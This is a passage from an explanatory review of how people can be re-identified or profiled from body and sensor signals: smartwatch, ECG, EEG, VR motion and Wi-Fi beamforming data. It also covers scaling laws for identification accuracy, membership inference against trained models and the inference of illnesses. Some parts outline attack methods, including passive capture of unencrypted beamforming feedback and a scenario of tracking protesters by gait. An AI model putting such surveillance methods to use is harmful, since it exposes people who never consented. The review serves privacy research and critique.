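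Na and colleagues also tested their model without assuming that everyone appeared in both the training and test data. A fifth of the people appeared only in the training data and another fifth only in the test data, and the model could return "no match". It was right for 90.5% of adults. The researchers expect accuracy to fall substantially if fewer people appear in both datasets.

A test like this may also understate the long-term danger. In an editorial on the study, quoted by MedCity News, Thomas McCoy of Harvard Medical School and Michael Hughes of Tufts University pointed out that digital records can be copied perfectly and for ever. This makes re-identification "a threat that outlives the patient", because somebody may later combine the records with datasets and methods that did not exist when the records were published.

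### What a few seconds from a smartwatch can do

The evidence that people are easy to re-identify from wearable data comes largely from small studies. *Slice it up* (Lange, Christen and colleagues, 2023) cites a systematic review of 72 studies by Chikwetu and colleagues, which concluded that most methods of re-identifying people from wearable devices need very little data from each person. Hallaj and colleagues found the same in their review of fitness trackers, where every study reported high accuracy. They add that re-identification from continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear, has been up to 86% accurate.

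These reviews are good evidence that short recordings can be distinctive, but weaker evidence that someone can be identified in a large population on a later day. For accelerometer-based gait, Koffman and colleagues say that the largest earlier dataset had 175 people and the others had 50 or fewer. Their own results worsened sharply when they used more people or data from another day.

Lange and colleagues built an attack on smartwatch data that needs no training. It uses dynamic time warping, which measures how similar two series are when one runs slightly faster or slower than the other. The method can match one point to several neighbours, and it searches all the permitted alignments for the one with the smallest total difference. For example, the series 1, 3, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 3, 1 differ by 0, 2, 2 and 0 when compared point by point, a total of 4. Time warping can line up the two peaks,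 which reduces the distance to 0.

The attacker starts with a short sample from a known person and a set of longer recordings without names. The most successful version of the attack cuts each longer recording into overlapping slices as long as the sample, measures the distance from the sample to each slice, and keeps the smallest. It does this separately for pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and acceleration, then averages the four distances. It chooses the recording with the lowest average as the match.

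Lange and colleagues tried this on 15 people who had each worn a wristband for about 36 minutes in a laboratory stress study. A 16-second sample was enough to match all 15 correctly. They then used a generative network to make recordings for 10,000 artificial people. The attack again matched every sample correctly, but it needed samples of about nine minutes. Searching the 10,000 recordings took around two minutes on one processor core.

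The perfect scores are probably weak evidence of how well real attacks would work. Each sample came from the middle of the recording that the attack then searched, with about 16 seconds removed on either side. Skin temperature changes slowly, so a person's temperature a minute later makes them easy to identify, and no sample came from another day. The artificial people are also a weak test, because the network that generated them had learned from the same 15 volunteers.

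One result also suggests a flaw in the test. When the researchers added a rule rejecting matches above a certain distance, the best cut-off for the real data was zero. Two separate stretches of a live signal would hardly ever match exactly, but a distance of zero would be expected if part of the sample had remained in the recording. The researchers instead interpret the result as a sign that the recordings were closely aligned.

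### Linking heartbeats

An ECG differs between people because of the shape of the heart, the path the electrical impulse takes through it and how the nervous system regulates it. The first attempt to identify people from their ECGs, in 2001, matched recordings taken during the same visit. Koffman and colleagues mention a later study that reached about 90% accuracy with 20 people who wore ECG sensors in daily life.

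Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, tested whether someone could link a published ECG to a recording obtained elsewhere, such as from a wearable, a telehealth service or a leaked medical file. They combined five public collections and report 109 people in total, although the listed collections add up to 106. Their model, a type of neural network called a vision transformer, takes about eight seconds of ECG, scores it against each known person and labels it "unknown" if no score passes a threshold.

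The reported accuracy is 85%. At the researchers' preferred threshold, the model mistook 15.6% of unknown people for known ones and rejected 12.8% of known people, for an overall error of 14.2%. These figures have been widely repeated, for example in Help Net Security's *Your heartbeat could reveal your identity, even in anonymized datasets*, but the researchers sampled the attacker's data from the same public collections that they then attacked, without using any outside recordings.

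They also tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker who could train on everybody in the public data reached 86% accuracy, which the researchers call an unrealistic best case. Accuracy was 74% in the scenario they consider realistic, where the attacker doesn't know which people appear in both datasets.

Even that figure may be too high. The five collections came from different equipment, with original sampling rates from 128 to 1,000 samples a second, and three consist of patients with particular heart conditions. As with pooled EEG recordings from different headsets, a model may narrow the search by recognising which collection a recording came from, leaving seven people in one case.

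The error rates are also puzzling. A stricter threshold should make the model reject more people, both strangers and those it knows. As the threshold rose, the model accepted fewer strangers but also rejected fewer known people. Something else must have changed between the tests, so the 14.2% is best taken as a rough figure.

Watches record the optical pulse far more often than an ECG, so recognising people by their pulse would matter more for most wearers. Wang told Help Net Security that the team had reproduced the attack on optical pulse data from a smartphone dataset, with success rates comparable to those for ECG, but gave no numbers.

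### Head and hands in virtual reality

The strongest evidence that movement can identify someone in a large group comes from Beat Saber, a virtual reality game in which players slice oncoming blocks in time to music. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion* (2023), Nair, Guo and colleagues studied about 2.7 million recordings that 55,541 players from more than 40 countries had uploaded to BeatLeader, a public leaderboard.

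A virtual-reality headset and its two hand controllers report their position and orientation at least 60 times a second. For each block a player hit, the researchers calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of every measurement, separately for the second before the hit and the second after it. They added 22 facts about the block and the cut, such as the cut's angle and speed, for a total of 232 numbers per hit.

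A single model for all 55,541 players would have needed almost 4 terabytes of memory, so the researchers divided the players among ten models, then shuffled them and divided them again. The right person usually scores highly in both rounds, while a stranger with similar data is less likely to. A third round compared players whom the first two had tended to confuse.

After training on five minutes of movement per person, the system picked the right player out of 55,541 in 48% of cases when given two seconds of movement, 73.20% when given ten seconds and 94.33% when given 100 seconds. The training and test recordings came from separate sessions, almost always on different days.

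This is far better than the 5.2% for walking on a later day, even though this group was five times as large. The sensors probably explain much of the difference. The positions of a headset and controllers reveal the player's height and arm reach, whereas a wrist accelerometer doesn't measure position. Nair and colleagues estimate that such body measurements alone could distinguish up to about 4,000 people. Distinguishing more people than that requires differences in how they move, and movement features contributed 73.9% of the information the model used.

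The game also makes players easier to compare because they all react to the same kinds of block, whereas people's everyday walks can differ widely in place and purpose. Practice makes players consistent, and those with at least 100 recordings were identified more than 99.5% of the time.

The test was closed-set, players mostly used their own equipment, and Nair and colleagues could not say whether the method would work outside Beat Saber.

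In *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification*, Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues (2026) report that Rack and colleagues identified people across five games with 78.5% accuracy. They also cite work by Miller and colleagues in which verification across three makes of headset had equal error rates between 1.38% and 7.78%, so changing headsets seems to matter much less for VR identification than for EEG. Accuracy still fell over time, from 86% to 71%, in a 2023 field study by Liebers and colleagues, which suggested collecting new reference data about every nine months.

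Frizzo and colleagues compared eight kinds of neural network on recordings of 71 people who played the adventure game Half-Life: Alyx for about 45 minutes on each of two days. Players walk around, solve puzzles and fight, so the recordings contain no single repeated action. The researchers trained the networks on the first day's recordings and tested them on the second day's. All eight kinds ranked the right player higher when they had a longer recording. Convolutional networks were among the best, and a transformer did worst, probably because there was too little data to train it.

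Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of privacy research on virtual and augmented reality, found 134 papers on movement data, of which only 34 existed in August 2022. Sixty-two of the papers describe attacks, and 49 of those are about recognising people. Results are hard to compare because the number of candidates varies so much. In the papers that test defences, it ranges from 4 to 56,082 people, with a median of 61.

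Ibragimov and colleagues also point out that an attacker doesn't need access to the headset. Other players can record an avatar on screen and estimate its user's movements. Someone who changes their username and avatar still moves the same way, so an observer with recordings of both accounts could link them.

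## Recognising a person from radio reflections

Unlike a watch or headset, which records only its wearer, a radio receiver records anyone who moves near the path between it and a transmitter, including people who carry no device and don't know they are being measured. Researchers have used Wi-Fi signals to pick the right person out of 161 with 99.5% accuracy. But nearly all such scores each come from a single room on a single occasion, and in a stricter test in 2026, accuracy fell to about 1% within a few months.

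### How a walking body changes the signal

A wave reflected from a person adds to the direct wave if the two arrive at the receiver in step, and partly cancels it if it arrives half a wavelength behind. As the person walks, the reflected path changes length, and the received strength rises and falls once for every wavelength of change.

In *XGait*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used radio waves at 5.31 GHz, which are about 5.6 centimetres long. Someone who walks at one metre a second towards a transmitter and receiver standing side by side shortens the reflected path by two metres a second, so the signal fluctuates about 35 times a second. The torso produces the strongest fluctuation. The arms and legs speed up and slow down during each step, which adds weaker fluctuations at other frequencies. A plot of these frequencies over time contains information about a person's speed, step rate and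 limb swing. Body size also affects the signal, since a larger body blocks and reflects more of it.

The fluctuation also depends on the direction of walking. If the same person walks across the room instead of towards the antennas, the path length changes more slowly and the plot looks different. The signal therefore describes a walk relative to one pair of antennas, which helps explain why recognition often fails when the antennas or the room change.

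Software can't normally read channel state information, the receiver's record of these changes, from a Wi-Fi chip without modified firmware, which exists for only a few models. Beamforming feedback is easier to get. Since Wi-Fi 5, routers have been able to time the signals from several antennas so that they add up at the phone or laptop receiving them. To do this, the router needs to know how the signal changes on the way, so it regularly sends a test packet. The receiving device measures its channel state information, compresses it into a set of angles and sends these back unencrypted. Anyone in range can record the angles with an ordinary Wi-Fi card, without the network's password. One recorder can collect feedback from every device that answers the router. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) cites a finding that fewer than 6% of Wi-Fi devices in use let software extract channel state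 information, while more than half supported beamforming feedback in 2023.

Radar works in a similar way but sends out a signal designed for sensing. Millimetre-wave radar, which many cars use, has a wavelength of a few millimetres and returns a sparse cloud of points with their distance and speed. *ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of these radars can detect the tiny chest movements caused by breathing and heartbeat, so they can recognise people who are keeping still. But radar needs dedicated hardware, whereas Wi-Fi is already in most homes.

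### What the network learns

Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, fed beamforming feedback to a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step. Each feedback report contained 740 numbers (ten angles for each of 74 groups of frequencies), and about ten reports arrived each second. The network's last layer gave each enrolled person a score. The researchers did almost no processing beforehand because they wanted to know what an attacker without radio expertise could do.

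Avola, Emam and colleagues at La Sapienza University in Rome trained a network to produce embeddings instead (*WhoFi*, 2025), so their system can enrol a new person without retraining.

Neither method requires the network to use gait. It can use anything that distinguishes the people in the training data, which might be their walk, their build, a coat, or a small change in the equipment between participants. Avola and colleagues argue that Wi-Fi waves also pass through bones and organs and pick up a signature from them, but their experiment can't show whether the network used that signature.

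### High scores from a single visit

The Karlsruhe study recorded 197 people in November 2024. Each walked through a laboratory 20 times in both directions at a normal pace, then fast, with a backpack, with a crate of bottles and through a turnstile. Two TP-Link routers provided separate networks for measuring beamforming feedback and channel state information, and antennas were placed in four positions. Some recordings failed, which left usable beamforming feedback for 161 people and channel state information for 170.

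The researchers trained on 80% of the normal walks and tested on the rest. Beamforming feedback identified the right person 99.5% of the time, compared with 82.4% for channel state information. This surprised them because the feedback is a compressed version of the same information. They suggest the compression may remove noise.

The feedback model also recognised people reliably when they walked fast or carried something, although it had trained only on normal walks. An antenna in the next room worked almost as well as those in the laboratory. But a model trained on one antenna position and tested on another mostly scored below 5%. The best score was just over 25%, when the two antennas were at the same spot but different heights.

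Todt, Morsbach and Strufe also checked whether the model had learned to recognise the recording session. They had recorded the empty room for 45 seconds before participants came in, and they had the model match these recordings to participants. The correct participant was among its top two predictions only 2.34% of the time, so the model probably didn't rely on background radio conditions alone. The test doesn't rule out that it used clothing, or an effect of the session that appears only when someone is in the room.

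*WhoFi* is a much smaller test. It used a public dataset of 14 people who each took 60 short walks between two TP-Link routers in one test area, wearing a T-shirt, a T-shirt and coat, or both with a backpack. The best network ranked the right person first 95.5% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. The training set contained 39 walks per person and the test set 21, so all three outfits probably appeared in both. The result shows that clothes need not prevent recognition when the system has been trained on them, but it is little evidence of how well the system would recognise someone in a new coat.

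Bhatia and colleagues recorded 154 people in a room of three by four metres, each for a minute in each of 17 positions or activities, 14 of them static. A Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, measured the signal between a router and a laptop about a metre from the person. The model trained on 11 of each person's minutes and was tested on three others. It identified the person correctly 79% of the time from six seconds of signal and 85% from a full minute, and the right person was among its top five candidates more than 99% of the time.

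The errors suggest that the model was partly recognising something other than the person. In 62% of them, it chose the participant numbered just before or after the right one, compared with about 1% if the errors were random. If the numbers follow the order of recording, the model tended to confuse people measured one after another, perhaps because the equipment or the room changed gradually. Bhatia and colleagues list this as one possible explanation, along with similarities between participants. The model was also poor at rejecting strangers. When the researchers kept 31 people out of training, the AUC for telling them from enrolled people was about 0.75.

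### A new day, a new room and different clothes

The strongest evidence on whether recognition lasts comes from a second Karlsruhe study, *MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded 199 people with eight kinds of sensor at once, and 64 of those people came back at least once, in February or March 2025. In the first test, the researchers trained and tested on walks from the same session. In the second, they tested on the February session and trained on the others. The table shows the best result for each of six sensors across all the recognition systems and positions tried. Guessing among 199 people would succeed about 0.5% of the time.

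| Sensor | Same session | Different session |
|---|---|---|
| Video camera | 100% | 73% |
| Depth camera | 100% | 77% |
| Lidar (laser scanner) | 100% | 78% |
| Millimetre-wave radar | 83% | 9% |
| Wi-Fi channel state information | 99.6% | 2% |
| Wi-Fi beamforming feedback | 99% | 1% |

The cameras and the laser scanner still recognised most of the walks, so people's gait and build can't have changed beyond recognition. The radio systems had either not captured these traits or had mixed them up with features of the session. *MultiGait* suggests that the design of the networks may be partly responsible, since most of the radio systems learn to assign a label to each recording, while most of the camera systems learn to compare recordings. The researchers don't know whether better networks would solve the problem or whether the radio signals lack stable information. The 99.5% from the first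 study may also partly reflect features of the session, because that study used the same recognition system and only one session per person.

Small studies can overstate how accurately radar identifies people. One system, mmGaitNet, originally reached 90% with 10 people. The Karlsruhe researchers got between 60% and 81% with 10 people from their own dataset, and between 23% and 58% with all 199, in the same session. Larger radar datasets are now appearing, such as *MMGait* (2026), which contains walks by 1,015 people in front of a radar and four other sensors, including one walk after a change of clothes.

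Changing the room reduces accuracy about as much as changing the day. Xu and colleagues recorded 27 people in a laboratory, a home and a meeting room, using Wi-Fi and a 19 kHz tone that most adults can't hear. For the ten people who had walked in all three places, a model trained in one place performed close to chance in another. Even within the home, a Wi-Fi model identified the walker in 38.9% of walks by 19 people when tested on a path it hadn't trained on, compared with near-perfect accuracy when the training and test walks shared paths.

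Bhatia and colleagues found a similar drop in a dataset of six people, up to five of whom were in the room at once. A recording counted as correct only if the model correctly determined whether each of the six was present. The model got about 95% of recordings right when it had trained on data from the same room, but only 14% to 28% in a room that was not in the training data.

Clothing seems to matter less, though the evidence is limited. Six of the people in *XGait* came back on several days within a week, dressed as they liked. The model kept what the researchers call reasonable accuracy, but Wi-Fi did much worse than sound. They think this is because fabrics differ in how they absorb and scatter radio waves.

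### From laboratory to living room

Most of these experiments used unofficial firmware or generated extra traffic to get enough measurements. The IEEE's 802.11bf standard, published in September 2025, makes sensing an official function of Wi-Fi. It lets one device request that another take part in sensing, agree on how often to measure and receive the results. The standard covers how devices measure, while manufacturers and service providers decide what to infer from the measurements. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe warned that the planned standard had no privacy protections and urged the IEEE to add some or abandon beamforming entirely.

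Home products such as Comcast's WiFi Motion already detect movement without the new standard. This is much easier than identifying someone, because the software only has to detect a change in the signal and doesn't need examples of each person's walk. Comcast's statement that its feature cannot identify anyone is therefore plausible, but the same kind of signal could be used to identify people if someone collected those examples.

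A resident can choose whether to turn such a feature on, but guests, cleaners, children and perhaps neighbours behind a thin wall can't, and they may not know about it. People can take off a watch, but they would have to stay away from the place to avoid radio sensing.

Todt, Morsbach and Strufe describe how someone might exploit this. Suppose a state controls a device within range of a café's Wi-Fi. On ordinary days, it records people walking past and labels each recording with the address the person's phone broadcasts. On the day of a protest, some of them leave their phones at home, as civil rights groups often advise, but the system links their walk to the earlier recordings. The attacker doesn't need a name at first and could wait for the person to pass again. Modern phones often change the address they broadcast, which makes this harder for an outsider, but a network that a phone joins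 regularly can usually still recognise it.

Recognising someone would also link other inferences to them, such as emotions estimated from radio reflections or Parkinson's disease detected from breathing at night.

### How large the practical risk is

The risk is arguably still small. The protest attack requires the system to recognise people on a different day, when the Karlsruhe group's own system fell to about 1%, and to cope with crowds. *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification* (2026) tested several methods for separating people who walk at the same time, using the cheap ESP32 chip, and found that all of them left people's signals heavily overlapping. The researchers attributed this mainly to the limits of the sensor. Cameras or phones are usually a better way to find out who is in a street or building.

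An attacker can retrain a model on recordings from a new room. In *XGait*, accuracy in a new room rose sharply after the model had trained on 2% of the recordings from it, roughly five walks per person. Bhatia and colleagues needed more data. Their model got 31% to 36% of the test recordings right with 15 recordings from the new room, and 82% to 93% with 376. *CSI-Agent* (2026) describes systems that adapt gesture recognition to a new place from one labelled example of each gesture, although recognising a gesture is easier than recognising a person.

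This reply is strongest for homes. The router stays in one place, only a few people live there, and the phones that connect to it show who is probably at home. A provider could keep retraining on new days and would have to choose among perhaps four people instead of 199. Recognition would probably work far better there than the *MultiGait* test suggests, but the experiments here didn't follow a household for months. The reply is much weaker for strangers in public, where an attacker has few labelled recordings and must also reject everyone who isn't on the list.

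There are few good ways to prevent such recognition. Sending beamforming feedback less often barely helps, since accuracy in the first Karlsruhe study fell only slightly when the researchers deleted many of the reports. Adding noise to the signal can hide people from sensing based on channel state information, but it also slows the network. Encrypting the feedback would stop outsiders without the password, but it would require a change to the Wi-Fi standard and might make some devices incompatible. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes a form of feedback with a mathematical privacy guarantee, which its designers say preserves connection quality. Even this would not protect people from the router's operator if the router measures the channel itself.

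## From a match in a small dataset to a named person

In the experiments on brain, movement, heartbeat and radio recordings, a correct answer was almost always a participant number or an account, not a name. Researchers and reporters often call such results "re-identification", but the word can mean three things: that a recording is unique, so no other person's in the dataset looks the same; that a model has correctly linked two recordings from the same person; or that a recording has been tied to a name, which is what most people fear.

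### Unique, linked or named

Whether a recording is unique depends on who else is in the dataset. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, distinguish a record that is "sample unique" from one that is "population unique". A 93-year-old man may be the only one in a study of 200 people, but one of hundreds in his city. Ordinary facts can make someone unique in a whole country. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, calculated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

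Hallaj and colleagues propose the term "pseudo-reidentification" for finding a pattern in body signals that singles someone out without linking it to a known person. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026) goes further and treats raw wrist motion as a biometric identifier. It cites the WristPrint study, which re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of data.

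A recording can be unique without being linkable to another. A recording of random noise would be unique in any dataset, but nobody could match it to a second recording. To link two recordings, a model needs a pattern that lasts from one to the other, which is why accuracy falls so much when researchers test on a later day. Even a correct link reveals a name only if one of the recordings already has one. The ECG attack by Wang and colleagues, for example, matched samples to participant labels in public collections rather than to names.

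### What an attacker needs

Unnamed recordings are easy to find, and there will be more. According to Nebeker and colleagues, a 2023 policy from the US National Institutes of Health requires all the researchers it funds to share their data. Named recordings are much harder for a stranger to get. Device makers, hospitals and some employers have them, so those best placed to name the person in an unnamed recording are often organizations that person already deals with.

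*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emotiv, which sells EEG headsets, trained a foundation model on its own data and on a public archive from Temple University Hospital. That archive contains recordings from about 15,000 patients. If an Emotiv customer was once a patient there, the company might in principle be able to find that person's hospital recording.

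Matching a customer's headset recording to a hospital recording would probably be difficult, because the two have to come from compatible sensors. Software can convert one sampling rate to another, but it can't recover signals from places that had no electrode. When Fallahi and colleagues enrolled people on one headset and verified them on a very different one, the error rate was around 40%. The headset recording might also be ten years newer than the hospital's.

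Finally, the person has to be in the dataset, and the dataset has to be small enough to search.

### How false matches add up

Suppose an attacker compares a named recording with *N* unnamed ones, one of which is from the same person. The other *N* − 1 come from strangers, and each has a probability *f* of passing the similarity threshold. The expected number of wrong matches is *f*(*N* − 1). If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no wrong matches is (1 − *f*)^(*N* − 1), because every stranger has to fall below the threshold. The table shows the results when *f* is 0.1%.

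| Candidates | Expected wrong matches | Chance of no wrong match |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Almost nil |

An attacker can often use a few demographic facts to narrow a large population to a small group of candidates. In a city of a million people, knowing someone's sex leaves about 500,000 candidates. Also knowing their year of birth leaves perhaps 6,000, and knowing which of 30 districts they live in leaves about 200. This is why demographic facts mattered so much in the study by Na and colleagues.

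A strict threshold also misses true matches. At *f* = 0.1%, the EEG system of Fallahi and colleagues rejected the right person about half the time. If a search of 200 candidates with this system returned exactly one match, then by the same arithmetic there would be about an 83% chance that it was the right person. With 1,000 candidates, the chance would be only 50%. If there was only an even chance that the person was in the dataset, the figure for 200 candidates would fall to about 63%.

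To have an 82% chance of no wrong match among a million people, *f* would have to be about one in five million. Most laboratory studies are far too small to measure a rate that low, since 100 participants form only 4,950 pairs.

The assumption of independence is often wrong, and the error can go in either direction. Some people have ordinary recordings that resemble many others, while other people's resemble almost nobody's. Suppose one person in ten has a 1% chance of matching each stranger, and the other nine have no chance. The average false match rate is still 0.1%. But among 1,000 candidates, the average chance of no wrong match is 90% instead of the formula's 37%, and it stays at 90% among a million. The formula greatly underestimates this chance for the nine distinctive people and overestimates it for the ordinary one.

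The false match rate among the 200 candidates left after narrowing the field is probably higher than the rate measured on a mixed group, so 82% is likely too high. People of the same age and sex tend to be closer in height and gait than people picked at random, and if one clinic recorded them all, their recordings also share the quirks of its equipment.

### A law for larger populations

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, take these differences between people into account. They start with an attacker who knows a few exact facts about someone. People who share the same facts form a group, and the attacker has to guess within it, so each person in a group of four has a 25% chance of being identified correctly. Every group, whatever its size, therefore adds one correct guess on average, so the expected accuracy,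 which they call κ, is the number of groups divided by the number of people. If ten people fall into six groups, κ is 60%.

To forecast accuracy, they need to know how many new groups appear as the population grows. They use a statistical model called a Pitman-Yor process, which can be described as adding people one at a time. When there are *n* people in *k* groups, the next person starts a new group with probability (α + *dk*)/(*n* + α), and otherwise joins an existing one, more often a large one. The two parameters, α and *d*, give this expected accuracy:

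κ(*n*) = [Γ(1 + α) Γ(*n* + *d* + α) / (Γ(*d* + α) Γ(*n* + α)) − α] / (*nd*)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. In a large population, κ is roughly proportional to *n*^(*d* − 1). Making the population ten times larger reduces accuracy to about 20% of its original value when *d* is 0.3, but only to about 80% when *d* is 0.9, because people with new, rare patterns keep appearing. Rocher and colleagues convert the two parameters into the entropy, which measures how much information the attacker's facts carry, and the "tail complexity", which measures how common rare patterns are.

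The paper gives the example of a method that is 99% accurate among 100 people and 80% accurate among 1,000. The law forecasts about 21% accuracy among 10,000. The method would then correctly identify about 2,100 people, compared with 800 in the group of 1,000, but most of its answers would be wrong.

### How well the law fits

Rocher and colleagues tested the law on 476 accuracy curves. They fitted it to a small part of each population, forecast the accuracy for the whole, and compared the forecast with the actual accuracy. When they fitted it to a tenth of the population, the typical error was 5.1 percentage points for exact facts and 10.2 points for machine-learning methods. An exponential curve, the shape of the false-match formula, was off by 15.5 and 17.5 points.

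Body signals fall under the machine-learning methods, for which the law has weaker support. The law assumes that a person's pattern never changes, so there is no theoretical guarantee that it holds for recordings that vary from day to day. The machine-learning data came from faces, GPS traces, phone contacts and written texts, and included no EEG, gait or heartbeat recordings.

The walking study by Koffman and colleagues provides another check on the law because it reported accuracy for several group sizes. With *d* = 0.3 and α = 111, the law closely fits the basic model's results for groups of 100, 500 and 1,000 in the test that mixed days. It then predicts 16% accuracy for 5,000 people and 9% for all 13,367, close to the actual 15% and 9.7%. If every stranger instead had the same fixed chance of outscoring the right person, the model's 78% accuracy among 100 people would imply only 8% among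 1,000, but the actual figure was 37%.

The law was less accurate on the harder test, which used data from a later day. A curve fitted to the results for the same three group sizes gives about 6% for 5,000 people, but the actual figure was 2.1%, probably because each person supplied a small share of the training data.

### What a score from fifty people can predict

Many of the studies of brain and heart signals had fewer than 100 participants. If a method is 99% accurate among 50 people, the scaling law predicts that its accuracy among a million people would be about 1.5% with *d* close to 0, or about 48% with *d* = 0.9. The score at 50 people can't show which value of *d* is right. A perfect score is even less informative because it gives no sign of where accuracy will begin to fall.

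Rocher and colleagues found that a face-recognition system and a method for identifying people by their writing had similar accuracy among 100 people. The law forecasts that the face system would still identify 62% of people from one photograph among the world's population, while the writing method loses accuracy quickly above 100 to 1,000 people. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) found that the risk from location data also fell only slowly as the dataset grew.

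Reporting accuracy at several group sizes would help, but a very small study would still be too small to forecast accuracy in a large population. Fifty people are 0.1% of a town of 50,000. When Rocher and colleagues fitted their model to only 0.1% of the population, its forecasts for machine-learning methods were off by 23 points, compared with 29 for random guesses.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to any one person's risk. Rocher and colleagues point out that some people are identifiable even when average accuracy is 5%, and that an attacker may be able to pick out the most unusual records. Someone with a rare gait or heart rhythm could be at risk in a dataset where almost everybody else is safe.

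### Finding out who trained a model

A model can also expose a person even when its training data stay private. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular person's data were used to train a model. If the training data came from an epilepsy clinic, the answer could reveal that the person was a patient there.

The usual attack relies on models making smaller errors on data they were trained on. The attacker feeds a person's recording to the model and checks whether the error is unusually small. Some recordings are easy for any model, so the attacker also trains "shadow models" to estimate what error to expect. These imitate the target model but learn from a different selection of people.

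Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, tried this on small models that predict the next 80 milliseconds of EEG. Each model was trained on one minute of EEG from each of 20 hospital patients. The strongest attacks identified all 20 patients with no false alarms by combining the evidence from all of a person's recordings. They caught only about 7% of single half-second records.

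That is a strong result, but the test favoured the attacker, who had the same recordings used to train the model. A headband company would have a different recording of the same person. Each run also included only 20 people outside the training set, so seeing no false alarms doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

Hanley and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had demonstrated membership inference on a brain foundation model, although others had done it on models for brain scans and EEG classification. Nobody appears to have published a demonstration since. Hanley and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains such a model on public epilepsy archives and its customers' headband data, then infers which customers took part in the epilepsy studies. But a company with both datasets could compare the recordings directly. Membership inference matters more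 when an outsider can use the model but can't see the archive.

The closest later result is for heart recordings. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of ECG model on each of five public datasets. One attack averaged a person's embeddings and measured how close the average was to those of known members. For two kinds of model, it detected every member of two small datasets. In the largest dataset, it detected at most 28% of members, at a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms.

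The attack could have succeeded by recognising the collection rather than the individual, because the people who were not in the training data came from other collections, recorded with different equipment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that revealing which institution someone's data came from is already a privacy risk. They are right, but the test can't show whether an attacker could tell which of a clinic's patients were in the training data.

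Large models trained on data from many people are probably harder to attack. Johansson and colleagues found that the risk was higher when the training data included fewer people, and Wang and colleagues found weaker leaks in larger, more varied collections. One of the EEG foundation models examined in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* was trained on data from 25,000 people in 92 datasets, over a thousand times as many people as in the experiment with 20 patients. If a hospital adapted such a model to a few dozen of its own patients, the conditions would be much closer to those in which the attacks worked.

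## Inferring illness, age and other lasting traits

A model can estimate a person's age, sex or health from a recording without being given the person's identity. If somebody later links the recording to a name, the estimates are linked to that person too, whether or not they are correct. Researchers have reported such inferences from EEG, wrist movement, pulse and breathing, many with accuracies above 90%. Some of these accuracies fall to little better than chance when the model is tested on people who were not in its training data. If an illness is rare enough, most of the people flagged by even a good detector do not have it.

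### How a trait shows up in a signal

Parkinson's disease destroys nerve cells that help control movement, so people who have it move more slowly, become stiff and often have a tremor. A wrist accelerometer can pick up the slowness and the tremor. *Transition dynamics modeling of pre-trained accelerometry representations for time to diagnosis* (2026) notes that doctors typically diagnose the disease only after 50% to 70% or more of these cells have died, while other symptoms, such as a REM sleep disorder, can appear years earlier. A watch may therefore be recording the effects of the disease during the years before diagnosis.

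In EEG, the traces of illness are mostly changes in the strength of the brain's rhythms. *EEG Frequency Bands in Psychiatric Disorders* (2019) reviewed 184 studies that reported such changes in people at rest. In the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry's *Using EEG data to differentiate between schizophrenia and depression*, weaker alpha waves helped a model tell people with either illness from healthy people. Alpha waves also differ a lot between healthy people, so one weak rhythm isn't enough to show that someone is ill, but a model can combine hundreds of small differences across rhythms and electrodes.

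To build a detector, researchers record people with and without a diagnosis and train a model to output the probability that a recording comes from someone with the illness. The trained model can then estimate this probability from any compatible recording, even if the person has never told anyone about an illness. A company doesn't need diagnoses from its own customers to build a detector, because some patient datasets are public. It could also ask customers about their health, use the answers as training labels, and run the model on everyone who left the question blank.

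### Illnesses classified from EEG

*What your brain activity says about you* (Scanlon, Pelzer and colleagues at Fraunhofer, 2025) reviews 43 studies that tried to classify 36 disorders from EEG recorded while people rested or slept. Depression was the most common target in the resting studies and insomnia in the sleep studies. The best accuracy from each study averaged 85.7% for rest and 90.3% for sleep.

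The resting studies used less than five minutes of signal on average, from about 34 electrodes. The sleep studies used about five hours of signal but only three or four electrodes, roughly as many as a consumer headband has. The samples were small, with about 40 people in a typical sleep dataset.

People may have strong reasons to hide some of these traits. The review mentions a 2018 study that distinguished people with alcohol use disorder from others with 98% accuracy, and a 2023 study that distinguished homosexual from heterosexual men at a rate of up to 83%.

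Mandal and Saxena, in *Disease Detector* (2024), used a consumer headset with one forehead electrode. In their scenario, someone takes a break from a meditation session or a game without switching the headset off, and a malicious app or web page keeps collecting the signal. Their models distinguished people with epilepsy from healthy people with 82% accuracy during activities such as sitting, 94% during light movement such as walking and 83% during running. The higher score for walking is a little surprising, since movement adds noise to EEG. The models may have used differences in how people moved or how the headset sat, as well as in brain activity.

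The Fraunhofer reviewers had reservations about the machine learning, or how it was described, in about a third of the studies. One of their criteria was whether the training and test data came from different people, which matters a great deal.

### When the model recognises the patient

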